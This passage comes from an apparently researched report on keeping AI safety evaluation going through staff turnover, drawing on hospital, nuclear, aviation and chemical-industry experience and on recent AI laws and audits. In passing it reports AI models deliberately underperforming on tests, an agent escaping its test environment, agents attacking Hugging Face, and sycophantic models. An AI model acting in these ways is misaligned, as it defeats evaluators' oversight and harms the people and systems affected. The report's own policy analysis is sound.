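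These losses are modest, at least for the people left behind. A testing team whose members each became 15% less productive would still function. An ordinary resignation may also do less harm than a death, because the person leaving can hand over their work and answer questions afterwards. But a bitter dispute could damage morale in ways that these studies do not measure.

Losing a key person can have benefits. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the scientist's field but outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leaders while the star was alive. A company has fewer outsiders ready to step in than a scientific field does, but a new head of testing might well question a method that nobody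 had dared to criticise.

### Hospital programmes after their champion left

Hospitals often rely on a "champion", an enthusiastic doctor or nurse who persuades colleagues to adopt a safer practice. These champions are in much the same position as the AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

Regions Hospital in Minnesota started a programme in 1998 to stop doctors from overusing antibiotics. From 2001 it lost the programme's main infectious-disease doctor, its microbiologist and two of its pharmacists. *The Economic Impact of Starting, Stopping, and Restarting an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* (Ullman, Parlier and colleagues, 2013) reports that the hospital passed the daily checks to its ward pharmacists, who had to fit them in with their other duties. The programme struggled, and spending on antibiotics rose. Spending fell again after the hospital restarted the programme in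 2005.

The hospital revived the programme without a dedicated doctor or pharmacist, so it had not simply replaced the people it had lost. The ward pharmacists presumably knew a good deal about antibiotics throughout, and between 2002 and 2004 they seem to have lacked time and clear responsibility for the task more than skill. Spending is a crude measure of use, because prices change, and the study had no comparison hospital. Still, having four people who could cover for one another did not protect the programme, because all four left.

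A shared shock can also affect far more than one team. In early 2024, a nationwide disruption of South Korea's health system left a 2,446-bed hospital in Seoul so short of staff that it suspended its antibiotic programme. Kang, Son and colleagues (2026) found that after the programme restarted that November, use of the restricted antibiotics was 29.7% lower than expected from the earlier trend. No realistic number of trained deputies would have prevented the suspension, but the hospital could restart the programme quickly. An AI developer should plan how to rebuild a testing team as well as how to avoid losing one.

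Some practices seem to survive an interruption. When the pandemic stopped a similar programme at a hospital in southern Italy, the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics rose in some units, but not in wards where the programme had run for more than 30 months, according to *The Impact of the SARS-Cov2 Pandemic*. Doctors in those wards may have formed habits that no longer needed reminders, although the study covered only a short period after the programme stopped.

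It is hard to show that the champion makes the difference. *Presence of a Physician Safety Champion Is Associated with a Reduction* (Zavalkoff, Korah and Quach, 2015) used a champion's two maternity leaves from a children's hospital in Montreal as a natural experiment. Patients in intensive care had a urinary catheter on 39% of days when she was at work and on 44% when she was not. But the period without her includes the year before the hospital hired her. Within a single year there was almost no difference: 52% with her and 50% without in one year, and 38% for both in another. The infection rate did not change either. She may have had little effect, or her colleagues may have kept up the new habits while she was away, which is what a safety team would want.

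In *Sustained Performance of Cardiac Arrest Prevention in Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Units*, Mueller, Bailly and colleagues (2024) studied 17 hospitals that had worked together to prevent cardiac arrests in children. Twelve kept their gains over the next two years, while the rate of arrests rose by at least one percentage point at the other five. The original physician champion was still active at seven of the 12 and at one of the five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The remaining five of the 12 kept their gains without their original champion.

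The groups differed more clearly in their training for new staff. Seven of the 12 had made the programme part of induction, and none of the five had. However, the researchers made 20 such comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance. *Champions as catalysts for change* describes a champion whose replacement knew less about the work. Several other champions helped by teaching the newcomer, and existing practices continued, though new ones were delayed.

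A champion can also give up the role without leaving. Bravata, Miech and colleagues (2022), in *The Perils of a “My Work Here is Done” perspective*, followed six US veterans' hospitals after a year of outside help with treating brief, stroke-like attacks. The three that continued to improve all had a champion who had planned for the period after the help ended. At both hospitals that got worse, the champion had become inactive. At one of these, the share of patients who received all the recommended care fell from 18 of 23 to 3 of 16. Its champion said he no longer considered himself the champion, yet a colleague told interviewers that the changes had lasted. Six hospitals with so few patients cannot prove much, but a list of trained staff would not have shown that the champions had become inactive.

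Few studies follow such programmes for long. *Built to last?*, a review of research on how health programmes last, found that only 23% of the studies looked at what had happened five or more years later.

### Reviewing a change of staff like a change to the plant

Chemical companies have a way to look for these problems in advance, called management of change. An engineer who wants to replace a valve with a different type must usually have the change reviewed first. The reviewers ask what the old valve did, what could go wrong with the new one and what has to be ready before anyone installs it. Management of organisational change extends this to staffing, so managers review the risks before they cut a post, merge two teams or let an experienced operator retire without a successor.

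The review begins with a list of everything the person does for safety, including favours and habits that are not in any job description. The managers then name a new owner for each task and check that the new owner has the skill, time and authority to do it. They also consider the transition separately from the final arrangement, because two teams may work well after a merger but still miss a fault in the week they move. Someone other than the manager who wants the change should approve the plan and check a few months later whether the new owners are doing the work.

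At Regions Hospital, a review like this would have covered how many hours a day the checks took and which duties the ward pharmacists would set aside to make time for them. For the biology test, it would cover who knows why the threshold is 40, who can recognise when a model is deliberately underperforming, and whether the next launch should wait until the new owner has run the test once under supervision.

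Safety reviews of reorganisations grew out of accidents at companies that had reorganised without them. Those accidents show that reorganisations can be dangerous, but not how much a review reduces the danger. A review also needs somebody with the power to delay the change. Shuttle managers foresaw the risk of moving Boeing's engineers but carried out only part of their plan for managing it. Companies also usually dismiss people in a hurry, so the list of tasks has to be ready beforehand.

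### The price of a spare

Training a second person takes an expert's time, and so does keeping that person in practice. If a team runs a test 12 times a year, a single tester gets 12 runs of practice, but three who take turns get only four each. Running the test in pairs gives each person more practice but doubles the staff hours.

Redundancy also makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose each person with access to the biology questions has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. Each new person adds about one percentage point to the risk of a leak. With the 5% shared shock, the second person reduces the risk of losing the skill by about 15 percentage points, the third by 3 and the fourth by 0.6. If a leak and a lost skill are equally harmful, the developer should stop at three people. If a leak is ten times as harmful, it should stop at two. The developer can improve this trade-off by training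 deputies to run and interpret the test on harmless practice questions and giving them access to the real ones only when needed.

When several people can do a job, each may assume that another is doing it. At the veterans' hospital with the steepest decline, for example, a member of the team recalled that it "just kind of went to the individual members" to work out their own responsibilities. An easy remedy is to name one owner and one deputy for each test, however many other people know how to run it.

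### Why spare skill does not replace authority

Suppose three testers can run the biology test, but only the head of testing can get a launch delayed. If each of the four independently has a 20% chance of leaving, the chance of losing the ability to run the test is 0.8%. But the chance of losing either that ability or the authority to delay a launch is about 21%, and ten more testers could not bring it below 20%. A deputy with formal power to delay a launch would help far more.

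*Implementation of the BETTER 2 program* describes a clinic that had trained a practitioner to advise patients on preventing chronic disease, but she could practise only in collaboration with a doctor. When the doctor who had championed the programme left, she was unable to work because she still had the skills but no longer had the authority to use them. *Establishing and Sustaining a Culture of Evidence-Based Practice* reports that turnover among executives and senior staff interrupted support for a programme in Australian healthcare. Training more nurses would not have given the programme a new advocate in executive meetings.

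Some programmers who tried to rescue abandoned software had the same difficulty. Of the 27 who told Avelino and colleagues about barriers, five named lack of access to the main copy of the code. They could write repairs but not add them to the project, because the people who could have given them permission had already left.

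## How do safety lessons pass from one organisation to another?

Training deputies helps a company keep what it already knows, but it doesn't pass on what a competitor has learned. David Robinson had this sort of gap in mind when he left OpenAI and urged AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

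The nuclear industry also once had trouble passing safety lessons between organisations. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a review by a European association of safety specialists, lists two precursors of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, including one at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977. A relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling because their instruments gave misleading readings of how much water the reactor held. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about this incident. Eighteen months later, they made the same mistake but took more than two hours to find the valve, and part of the reactor's core melted.

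Three industries have built systems for passing on such warnings, and they give people very different reasons to take part.

| | Nuclear power (US) | Aviation (US) | Chemicals (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Power companies and visiting reviewers | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Companies, through national authorities |
| Who reads the reports first | An institute that the industry funds | Analysts working for NASA | National authorities, then the European Commission |
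| Who can see the lessons | Mostly members | Anyone | Anyone |
| Main reason to take part | Pressure from peers and insurers | Protection from punishment | A legal duty |

### Peer review at nuclear plants

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after Three Mile Island. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then reviewed each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies just for that review.

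The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up its findings. The plant then had to say what it would do about each problem. If a lesson would help other plants, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the site. INPO also writes reports on particular events, with recommendations for every plant (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

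Reviewers also learn from these visits. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 experts have taken part, and that they bring better techniques back to their own plants. This is a good way to spread tacit knowledge, because a visitor can watch how the staff of a well-run control room handle a fault.

INPO cannot fine anyone, but its members have strong reasons to cooperate. Once a year its president meets privately with the heads of the power companies and shows them the grade of every site, from 1 (best) to 5. The head of a company with a site graded 4 has to explain the grade on the spot. At dinner INPO congratulates only the sites graded 1. The industry's insurer also sees the grades and charges sites with better grades less. Every company knows that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

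Peer pressure seems to work best when a regulator backs it. From 1984, INPO reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job, and was not satisfied with the owner's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several executives lost their jobs.

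American reactors became more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident. NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate, because the NRC also tightened its requirements after the accident and owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. There are also no non-members to compare, since the power companies have belonged to INPO continuously, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The National Commission concluded only that INPO appears to have helped, which seems fair.

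INPO's privacy can keep safety warnings from the public. The GAO report *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 of its own public warnings because INPO had already alerted the industry. One of them would have covered wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO has already warned the plants.

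Sharing a lesson does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Nuclear operators worldwide set up an association to share lessons after the Chernobyl accident. Yet ESReDA notes that the Fukushima plant lacked hydrogen-removal equipment that most American and European plants had installed years earlier. Hydrogen explosions badly damaged several of its buildings in 2011.

### Confidential reports from pilots

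Aviation's system was also created after a warning stayed inside one company. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

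The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, has run the system since 1976.

Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude after mishearing an instruction. The pilot sends NASA a report, and an analyst with long aviation experience reads it and may phone to ask for details. NASA then returns the slip with the pilot's name on it and removes anything else that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. It then adds the report to a public database and retells the most instructive reports in a monthly newsletter.

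The FAA will generally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a mistake that was not deliberate if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA keeps the pilot's name long enough to ask questions, which it could not do if reports were anonymous. ESReDA points out that many successful voluntary systems work this way.

Pilots trust the arrangement, since NASA has received more than two million reports. It is much harder to say whether the reports have reduced accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. After the crash near Dulles, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground.

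The number of reports can't settle the question either, because a rise may mean more mistakes or more trust. ESReDA cites some evidence that the airlines with the fewest minor incidents are the most likely to have a major accident, and suggests that their staff get out of practice at dealing with trouble. Staff at these airlines may also be failing to report minor incidents.

### Chemical accident databases

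Since 1982, European law has required chemical companies to investigate major accidents and report them to the authorities. The authorities enter the findings in a shared database, now called eMARS, and the European Commission publishes the lessons. France, Germany and Japan have built their own databases.

*Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood, Koutelos and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the industry has become good at reporting accidents but not at using the reports. It lists four major accidents between 2013 and 2020 in which companies had failed to apply well-known lessons. The lessons from an explosion at West, Texas, include the danger of contaminated ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient with a long history of explosions, and those from an accident at Tarragona in Spain include where to put a control room. These cases show that lessons can go unused even when anyone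 can read them. They can't show how many accidents have been prevented by accident databases, because prevented accidents don't generate reports.

One problem is that the databases use different languages and categories, so it is hard to search several at once. Another is that many entries stop at the immediate cause. If a report attributes an accident only to a failed pump seal, readers elsewhere learn nothing new, because they already know that seals fail. The report leaves out whether the company had postponed maintenance to save money, which might be true of their own plant too.

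ESReDA found similar obstacles in other industries. Staff report less if they fear blame, or if their bonus depends on a year without incidents. Some companies' lawyers advise against keeping an incident database, because after an accident it could prove that managers knew of the danger. People who hear about an accident elsewhere often decide that it couldn't happen to them because they work differently. ESReDA also cites a study of Swedish railways, which found that almost one in five of the accident board's recommendations led to no action.

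Wood and colleagues suggest that AI could extract causes from old reports and find patterns across databases. INPO is already working with other nuclear organisations on a language model that will draw on more than 40 years of its records. Such tools should help people who look for a lesson, but they will help less when people don't know there is one to find, as at the space research centre that Anandayuvaraj and colleagues studied.

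### What AI developers share

AI developers have parts of all these systems, but most of those parts are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The agreement did not create inspections or grades like INPO's, and outsiders can't see what the members tell one another.

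Developers also publish a good deal of safety research. In 2025, researchers from rival companies, universities and institutes wrote a joint paper urging developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found some sycophancy in almost all the models it tested, including its own, a few months after OpenAI had explained the sycophancy problem in GPT-4o. These tests were the closest AI developers had come to an INPO review, although each company tested finished models and did not observe how the other's staff worked.

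The newest promise came in November 2026, when six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The alerts could be useful if somebody investigates each incident, records the cause and later checks what the other companies changed. Otherwise, they may end up like the entry about the failed seal.

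ESReDA suggests asking staff to name a recent incident elsewhere that led them to change something, a test that AI developers could use now. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for instance, a tester at any other developer should be able to say what their company checked and what it found.

### Trade secrets and competition law

Nuclear power companies had an unusual advantage in sharing safety lessons when they founded INPO, because they were regulated utilities that mostly did not compete for the same customers. An AI developer that admits to a fault may lose business to a competitor that learns from it. A disaster at one developer could still harm the others by provoking strict regulation, but losing customers is a more immediate worry.

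The oil industry is a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the head of ExxonMobil told the National Commission that "safety is not proprietary", but a senior US regulator warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential technology. Oil & Gas Journal agreed that the worry was legitimate and added that joint action by oil executives raises competition problems that are less serious for regulated utilities. INPO now has the same difficulty over confidentiality with start-ups designing new reactors. Gallier reports that it is drawing up non-disclosure agreements so that some of them will talk to it.

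Organisations could share many AI safety lessons while revealing little sensitive information. If the person who wrote the biology test told other developers that automatic graders can reject correct answers because of their format, every company could check its own grader without learning how to build a better model. An account of how an agent escaped from its test environment is more sensitive, because it might reveal how the company trains its agents or help someone repeat the escape.

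Removing the company's name from an incident report, as INPO and NASA do, would not protect a frontier developer very well. INPO could hide one site among 66, but there are so few frontier developers that their staff could often guess which one had the incident.

Competition law is a separate obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. Sharing a way to detect a fault is unlikely to break this rule, but agreeing to delay new models until everyone has fixed the fault might. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow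 exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The lawsuit is about a slowdown, so it does not directly threaten the exchange of incident reports, but it could still make company lawyers nervous about any meeting between rivals. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing technical lessons. Regulators might say, for example, that companies may discuss faults and tests but not prices or launch dates. Such guidance would not help when the lesson is that everyone should wait, because companies would then need to discuss launch dates.

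### What people take with them

Safety lessons also travel when people change jobs. Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. In September 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) announced Benton's move to METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

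People who change employers can bring tacit knowledge that no incident report would contain. The person who wrote the biology test will still distrust automatic graders, and may start by checking the new employer's grader, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the test's questions or the old threshold. But knowing whom to ask about what at their old company is of little use at a new one.

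Safety can therefore improve overall when a company loses a tester to another organisation. If safety testers are like the Mississippi paramedics, the old employer keeps part of what the tester knew and the new one gains most of it. The gain is probably largest when the new employer knows little about the subject, as a government agency might, and smallest when the tester moves between two companies with equally good teams.

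Legal terms can keep the most useful part of a safety lesson from reaching other organisations. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Under such a promise, an engineer could still apply their earlier experience in a new job but could not safely explain in public which management decision had caused a safety problem. Chemical accident reports also tend to leave out this kind of information.

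The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has about 60 people on loan from the nuclear industry at any time. They do not have to resign to work there, and they presumably take most of what they learn back to their employers. AI developers have no comparable scheme on that scale, so an expert who takes knowledge from one of them to another organisation has usually left the company.

### Should safety staff leave?

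In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to leave. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. Bengio thinks that shareholders, profit and fear of rivals constrain the companies' leaders, and does not expect sufficient regulation in time. Researchers could instead join groups without shareholders, such as LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded and to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Bengio is therefore also recruiting, though this does not make the argument wrong.

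In the article, Bengio also admits that he played down the risks for years, partly so he could keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others are now doing the same. In a November CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he again urged researchers who care about humanity to reconsider what they are doing. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* had gone further in 2025, arguing that even people who want to do only safety research at a frontier developer misunderstand the company's incentives.

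Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main argument for staying. Some work is also very hard to do from outside. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains a move in the opposite direction, from a charitable funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. An outsider can criticise that design but can't decide what the company trains the model to do. OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra also supports staying, since people inside the company ran the tests and acted on the results.

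Staff who stay can also speak out. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants more staff to object loudly from inside, and sometimes to quit and speak out. He thinks this works partly because companies are afraid of losing people they need. *Safety researchers should take public stance* likewise argues that safety staff at the companies should say publicly what they think of the race, although a commenter doubts that their silence is what prevents a ban. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned, key people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Because they stayed, they could still investigate incidents there.

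A researcher's threat to leave is most useful before they carry it out. A company may give them more computing power to stop them from resigning, but has no reason to once they have gone. The threat also has to be credible, so a team that nobody ever leaves may have little influence.

If many people took Bengio's advice at once, spare staff could not protect the companies against the shared shock. The companies would keep their models and most of their engineers but lose the people best able to say what was wrong with a new model. Those who stayed would probably be less worried on average, so the companies would lose motivation as well as knowledge. Evaluators would suffer too. METR may gain an experienced researcher in Benton, but to investigate an incident it also needs somebody competent inside the company to answer its questions, as Korbak did at OpenAI until his dismissal.

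The effect of a mass departure depends on what the companies do with their safety knowledge. If that knowledge mostly prevents dangerous releases, losing it would make the next few years more dangerous, even if the departure helped LawZero. Losing it might instead slow the race, as Bengio hopes, if it mostly reassures customers and lets the companies release stronger models sooner. Some evidence supports each view, and the balance may differ between companies and even between teams. An employee has a much better reason to stay if their objections have changed several launches than if they have changed none.

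People who decide to leave can limit the damage by training a successor first and negotiating what they will be free to say afterwards. Developers could also copy INPO and lend safety staff to evaluators or government institutes for a year or two, provided nobody reviews their own employer. This would not satisfy Bengio, since the staff would return to the companies. But the evaluators would learn how the tests really work, and each developer would find out whether it could manage without its expert while that person was still willing to return.

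## Can law and outside audit keep safety work going when the staff change?

Some AI regulation already exists, though Yoshua Bengio does not expect enough of it in time. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the EU has a code of practice for them, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. A company's legal duties remain when an employee leaves, so these texts should keep some safety work going. But the binding ones mostly require documents and reports, and most provisions about teams and resources are in the voluntary ones.

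### Three laws, a code and an accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, requires them to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days.

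New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and requires developers to register with a new state office. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law goes a significant step further than the other two states' laws by requiring a yearly outside audit.

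The other two states nearly did the same. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that a draft of California's bill required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual audit among the New York act's requirements in December 2025. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the amended text does not require an audit.

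The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer the most advanced models in Europe. Companies can meet those duties by following the EU's code of practice, but they may choose another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Bengio helped to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) published in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

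The White House accord is voluntary. It has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. On December 3 the White House announced that the companies had since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

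| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Binding | Binding | **Voluntary** way to meet binding duties | **Voluntary** |
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties under the AI Act from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Team and auditor by December 31, 2026; minimum control standards by January 31, 2027 |
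| People | No named post | Three contacts for the state | Three contacts; auditor assesses the power of senior staff | Framework allocates responsibility for risks | Internal team and board committee |
| Framework | Public, with yearly review | Public, with yearly review | Public, with yearly review | Unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office; assessment at least every 12 months | None |
| Records | Five years for anything the company redacts | Five years for anything the company redacts | The same, plus audit reports for the model's time in use and five more years | Log of how and why the framework changed | None specified |
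| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | Outside evaluation of some models | Yes, but no set frequency |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

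Of the five, only the accord explicitly calls for a team whose job is to check the safety controls. But it sets no minimum size or budget for the team, and it doesn't forbid a company to disband the team soon after the December deadline. A company that already has some safety staff could probably meet that deadline by giving them a new title.

Voluntary commitments can also weaken when the government changes. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained safety pledges from leading AI companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their pledges (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A new safety employee could hardly have relied on a pledge in an argument with a manager if the company wouldn't reaffirm it, though silence doesn't show that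 the company broke it.

A company could make its part of the accord binding by copying the four layers into its safety framework. California already penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, and New York and Illinois will too. If the company promised in its framework to have a testing team with a full-time head, it would have to keep one or publicly explain why it had changed the promise. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories declare themselves committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required", so they should have little reason to refuse.

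### When the head of testing leaves

Suppose the company with the biology test is subject to all three state laws and follows the EU code. Its head of testing, who designed the test and set the threshold at 40, resigns on March 1, 2028. A new model is due in April.

The company's published framework stays in force. If the company promised in it to run a biology test before every release, it has to run the test in April or risk a penalty, whoever is in charge. It also has to publish a summary of the results by the day of the release. If a critical safety incident happens before then, New York and Illinois will expect a report within 72 hours, even if the departing head used to write these reports.

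None of the three state laws requires a company to have a head of testing, a minimum number of testers or a testing budget, so they would not have made OpenAI fill the top job in its Preparedness team any sooner. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company decides what those practices are.

New York and Illinois do require companies to name three people, but only to answer the state's questions. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a company to renew its registration after any material change and lets the state charge it $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct false information. If the departing head was one of the three contacts, the company would probably have to name a replacement quickly, but it could leave the job of testing models for biological risks vacant without paying anything.

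Every three months, a company must also normally send the states a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. If only the head of testing did these assessments, the company might soon have nothing to summarise after that person left. Letting the assessments stop would break the law if the company's framework promised regular ones, but a vaguer framework might allow it.

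In April the new model scores 45, and somebody proposes raising the threshold from 40 to 50. If the published framework includes the threshold and the change is "material", the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The company could therefore release the model before publishing either. It could also justify the change by claiming, mistakenly, that 40 was always overcautious.

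Publication still makes it possible to catch the mistake, because the former head of testing can read the new framework too. Walsh and Ungson count former employees as part of a company's external archives, and the law gives those people a way to notice when the company needs what they know. This works only if the number was already public. The state laws require companies to describe how they define their thresholds, so a framework might refer only to "significant help to a novice" and leave the figure of 40 in an internal file.

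The EU code does more than state laws to preserve the reasons behind safety rules. State laws require companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but the code also requires them to justify their initial criteria. Kletz similarly advised writing the reason for a rule beside the rule. Under the code, companies must also log how and why each version differs from the last, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of confirming it. A company might still leave out a sentence about a faulty grader because it seems too trivial.

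The code also allows for the fact that companies forget. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the origins of an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company knows about the incident, and conclude that companies should record it in advance. The code also lists near misses among the possible reasons for an early review of the framework. This is an advantage, since NASA's managers and coal mine operators seem to have learned little from their own near misses.

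The code's provisions on staff are harder to assess from outside. A company that follows it must describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing each kind of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has sections on defining responsibilities and allocating resources. An earlier draft by METR (2025) also has one on qualified evaluation teams. If companies list actual posts and amounts of computing power in these sections, the AI Office could ask what happened to both after someone left. OpenAI would have found it much harder to withhold the 20% of computing power it promised Superalignment if it had owed a regulator an explanation.

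### What an outside auditor could notice

Illinois's audit requirement is the most promising of these duties for keeping safety work going, because it covers who holds authority as well as what is documented. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". If the head of testing had left, the auditor could ask who now had the power to delay a launch and whether that person had ever used it.

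The law also protects the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

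The company has to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. If a model is in use for two years and the auditor reports in the first, the company has to keep the report until at least seven years after the model's release. A new head of testing could use it to find out where the company departed from its rules, what reason it gave and what the auditor recommended.

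The head of testing could leave just after an audit. If the auditor finished in January 2028, the next audit might not start until early 2029, and a company that releases a model every three months could release three or four in that time without a competent head of testing. The state could reduce this gap by asking for a short extra review whenever the head of testing leaves, much as chemical companies review important changes in staff.

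Audit firms may also lose knowledge when their staff change. To protect its secrets, a developer may stop auditors from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from its offices. There are good reasons to do this with questions about biological weapons. But if the audit firm sends different people the following year, they may have to rely almost entirely on the final report to learn what looked strange last time. The developer could solve this by storing the auditors' notes at its own offices and letting the next team read them.

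Illinois also does not require the company to use the same auditor twice. A new firm may see faults the previous one had grown used to, but a company could also replace any auditor that asked awkward questions. The public reports will at least name the people involved, so outsiders can see whether a company changes auditors after each critical report.

The accord leaves nearly all of this open. Its four layers include an independent assessment, but the accord does not define independence, give the auditor a right to see particular documents or require anyone to publish the results. The companies could reasonably start with the Illinois rules, which they will probably have to follow from 2028 anyway.

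### Paperwork, candour and standing

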